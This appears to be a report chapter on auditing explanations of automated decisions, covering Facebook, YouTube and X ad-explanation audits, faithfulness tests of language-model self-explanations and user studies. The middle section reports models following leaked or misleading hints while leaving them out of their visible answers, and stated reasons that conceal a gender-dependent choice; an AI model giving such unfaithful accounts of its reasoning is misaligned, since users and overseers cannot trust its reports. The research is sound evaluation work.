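Outsiders can test a platform's ad explanations without rerunning its software by buying advertisements and comparing the explanations with the targeting they chose. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) did this on Facebook in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*. They recruited 35 people, mostly colleagues and relatives, whose browsers recorded 26,173 advertisements with their explanations. They then ran their own campaigns aimed at these participants, and 96 of the campaigns reached at least one participant.

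Facebook's explanations never showed more than one targeting attribute, even when the researchers used two or three. When they combined two attributes of the same type, all 52 explanations they collected gave the more common one. An advertiser could therefore hide a sensitive criterion behind a trivial one, such as using Facebook on a phone. In 65 campaigns the researchers chose no location, yet Facebook told users that the advertiser might want to reach people where they lived. This was misleading, although the word "might" kept it from being strictly false. The small sample hardly weakens these findings, because a few clear failures are enough to show that explanations are incomplete.

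Facebook has since changed both its explanations and its targeting, and advertisers now often let its AI choose the audience. Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, collected 3,868 advertisements from 201 users. Of the advertisements for local goods and services, 67 per cent came with only generic reasons, such as the user being an adult in the United States. Those reasons may have described the advertiser's choices accurately, but they did not explain why local people were shown the advertisements. Facebook's own software probably selected them.

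In the same study, Castleman and Korolova tested whether users could act on what they learned by randomly assigning some participants to tell Facebook that they wanted to see less advertising about parenting or weight control. Among those who did so for parenting, the share of related advertisements fell from 16 to 14 per cent over about two weeks, while it rose from 13 to 19 per cent in the control group. Neither this difference nor the one for weight control was statistically significant. They conclude that Facebook's ad control is ineffective, but only 74 people used it, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

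The most recent large audit covers the period since the Digital Services Act required platforms to explain advertisements. Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues (2026), in *A Year Under the DSA*, analysed 48,511 explanations shown to users in Germany. They compared how specific the platforms were:

| Platform | Explanations that gave specific values, such as an age range |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 99.6% |
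| Facebook | 98.6% |
| X | 76.8% |
| YouTube | About 1% |

A specific explanation can still be wrong, so Benzaamia and colleagues also tested the accuracy of YouTube's explanations. They made the same searches from four new profiles with different privacy settings and found 11 advertisements that appeared for all four. YouTube listed search terms as a reason for the profile with personalisation and search history switched on, but listed only the time of day and general location for the others. Since the searches and advertisements were the same, YouTube had probably used the search terms for all four profiles but disclosed this to only one. Eleven advertisements are too few to estimate how often this happens.

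Cai, Shenoy and Gupta, engineers at Meta, describe models that make unintuitive connections between people's activity and advertisements, and say each explanation must be ready within one or two seconds. These technical obstacles make a complete explanation unrealistic, but a platform can still disclose that its own predictions helped choose the audience.

### Reasons written by language models

Operators increasingly let language models write the explanations, and AI assistants explain their own answers. These explanations usually read well, which makes mistakes harder to notice. *FIRE* (2025) gives examples of generated recommendation explanations that offer generic praise or irrelevant details instead of the recommender's actual reasons. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) points out that scores for writing quality do not detect this problem because they do not test whether the stated factors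 affected the output.

A better test changes one thing in the input and checks both the answer and the explanation. Under the definition in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the explanation should mention the change if and only if it altered the decision.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, applied a similar idea to 12 openly available reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Each question came with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. In 10,506 cases, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. The visible answer did not mention the hint in 67 per cent of these cases. In most of those, the hint did appear in the model's reasoning, which users may never see. Models mentioned the hint only in their reasoning at rates ranging from 20 to 95 per cent.

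These figures are approximate because Young searched for keywords, which can miss a paraphrase, and because some models might have given the same wrong answer without the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which the choice among three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases changed the results by up to 12.9 percentage points. The pattern across hints is still informative. Models left a professor's opinion out of the visible answer less often than they left out improperly obtained information. Models might also tend not to mention a shop's instruction to favour profitable products, although Young did not test this.

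Explanations of more ordinary decisions are better, but still unreliable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation helps other language models predict what the first model will do in a similar case. The study used 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as heart disease and income. The explanations closed between 11 and 37 per cent of the gap between the predicting models' accuracy without them and perfect prediction. For example, raising accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent closes 30 per cent of the gap.

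However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, and its explanation was that it should not take active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men again, a pattern nobody could have found from the first explanation alone.

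It is unclear whether larger models solve the problem. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models described a change to the input that should reverse their own answer. The change worked more often for larger models, with a rise of 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. Mayne and colleagues also found improvement with size in two families of open models, but no clear trend among the commercial models they tested. The two studies measured different things, and an operator should test the model it uses.

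If a model changes its answer after being given a fact it said was missing, that does not always show that the stated reason mattered. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked models to choose between short profiles of films and other subjects, and to say what a rejected profile lacked. In about 32 per cent of specific complaints, the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. When the fact was missing, Rastogi inserted it and asked again. In one group of three models, adding the fact led models to choose the rejected option more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, with an odds ratio of 3.57. A second group showed no clear effect, and neither did the experiment's main planned comparison. Even the irrelevant sentence had more influence when added to the rejected profile than to one the model had not mentioned. Without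 the irrelevant sentence as a control, some of this influence would have looked like evidence that the stated reasons were genuine.

It is safer to have the language model word only the reasons that the operator has already established, and the bookshop should do this. In *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives*, one method identifies the past interactions that changed the recommendation, and a language model then turns them into a sentence. The operator still has to compare the sentence with the recorded reasons. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (2026) describes a subtler failure, in which the explanation is true of the product but cites a feature the customer does not care about. For example, a film may have won a prize for its costumes, but that does not explain why the service recommended it to someone who only watches films about space.

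### Whether explanations help people

People's opinions of an explanation are a poor measure of whether it helps them. *From latent factors to language* (2025), a user study of film recommendations, cites psychological research in which people were more likely to comply with a request that came with a reason, even a trivial one. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) includes untruthful explanations because earlier work found that these can also persuade people. A service that measures only clicks or satisfaction could therefore choose explanations that are persuasive but false.

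Bilgic and Mooney (2005) used a better measure in *Explaining Recommendations*, based on the idea that a good explanation should lead people to rate an item the same way they would if they knew more about it. They asked 34 people to rate books after seeing only an explanation, and again after seeing more information about the book. Explanations based on how similar customers had rated the book led people to overestimate it, while those based on keywords from the book's description were more accurate. The sample was small, but any shop could repeat the test by comparing what customers expect of a product with how they rate it later.

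Understanding a system does not necessarily help people use it well. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people used a model's predictions to estimate flat prices. Those who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output. But they did not follow its advice more closely when it was good, and seeing the workings made people worse at noticing large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

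*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested ways to reduce such over-reliance in an experiment with 199 people. Participants accepted bad advice less often when the design made them think first, for instance by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's, than when they only received an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. Such designs suit a landlord considering an applicant's score better than someone choosing a film, who is unlikely to want the extra step.

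Openness can also reduce trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that people who disclosed using AI for a task were trusted less. The research consisted of 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it mandatory prevented the loss of trust. But not disclosing is also risky, because trust falls even further if someone else exposes the use of AI, according to an article by the researchers for the University of Arizona.

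These experiments concerned people who used AI in their work, such as professors and managers, and others trusted them less because their use of AI seemed less legitimate. Customers probably already assume that software ranks the films on a streaming site, so explaining the ranking may not have the same effect. The amount of detail also seems to matter. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news readers, found that not every disclosure lowers trust. A loss of trust can also show that an explanation has worked, as when a customer trusts a recommendation less after learning that the shop earns more on it.

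There is less evidence on whether explanations help people contest a result. *Behind the Feed* (2026) examined 210 notices, labels and controls on six social media platforms and found that users had limited means to verify or challenge what the platforms told them, especially about rankings. The study did not measure whether people succeeded in using what the platforms offered. An operator could test whether an explanation helps people contest a result by planting an error. It might give 200 volunteers an invented tenant's profile containing someone else's noise complaint, show half of them the explanation and the other half only the score, and count how many in each group find the mistake and ask for the right correction.

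### Signs that an explanation is failing

Between formal tests, an operator can watch for simpler warning signs, such as people with very different histories receiving the same explanation. This can be legitimate, for instance if the service shows everyone the same bestseller, but a personalised result needs a reason that varies with the person. The operator can count how many different reasons its explanations give and how often it uses the most common one.

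Another warning sign is an explanation that gives reasons people cannot act on. A user who learns that she saw an advertisement because she is over 18 and lives in Germany can change neither fact. If hardly anyone uses the controls beside an explanation, the operator should check whether those controls can change any of the stated reasons. It should also check that using a control changes the results, because a control that does nothing makes the explanation misleading too.

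Complaints are the most informative sign because they can reveal wrong data that rerunning the recommender would not detect. For example, a viewer who says she never watched a space documentary may share her account with her brother. The removal test would have confirmed that the documentary drove the recommendation, so the explanation would have matched her profile even though the profile was wrong. The service should correct the profile and run the recommender again. If the explanation still cites the documentary, it does not depend on the data it is supposed to describe. A lack of complaints is weak evidence of accuracy if the explanations are too vague for viewers to spot a wrong entry.
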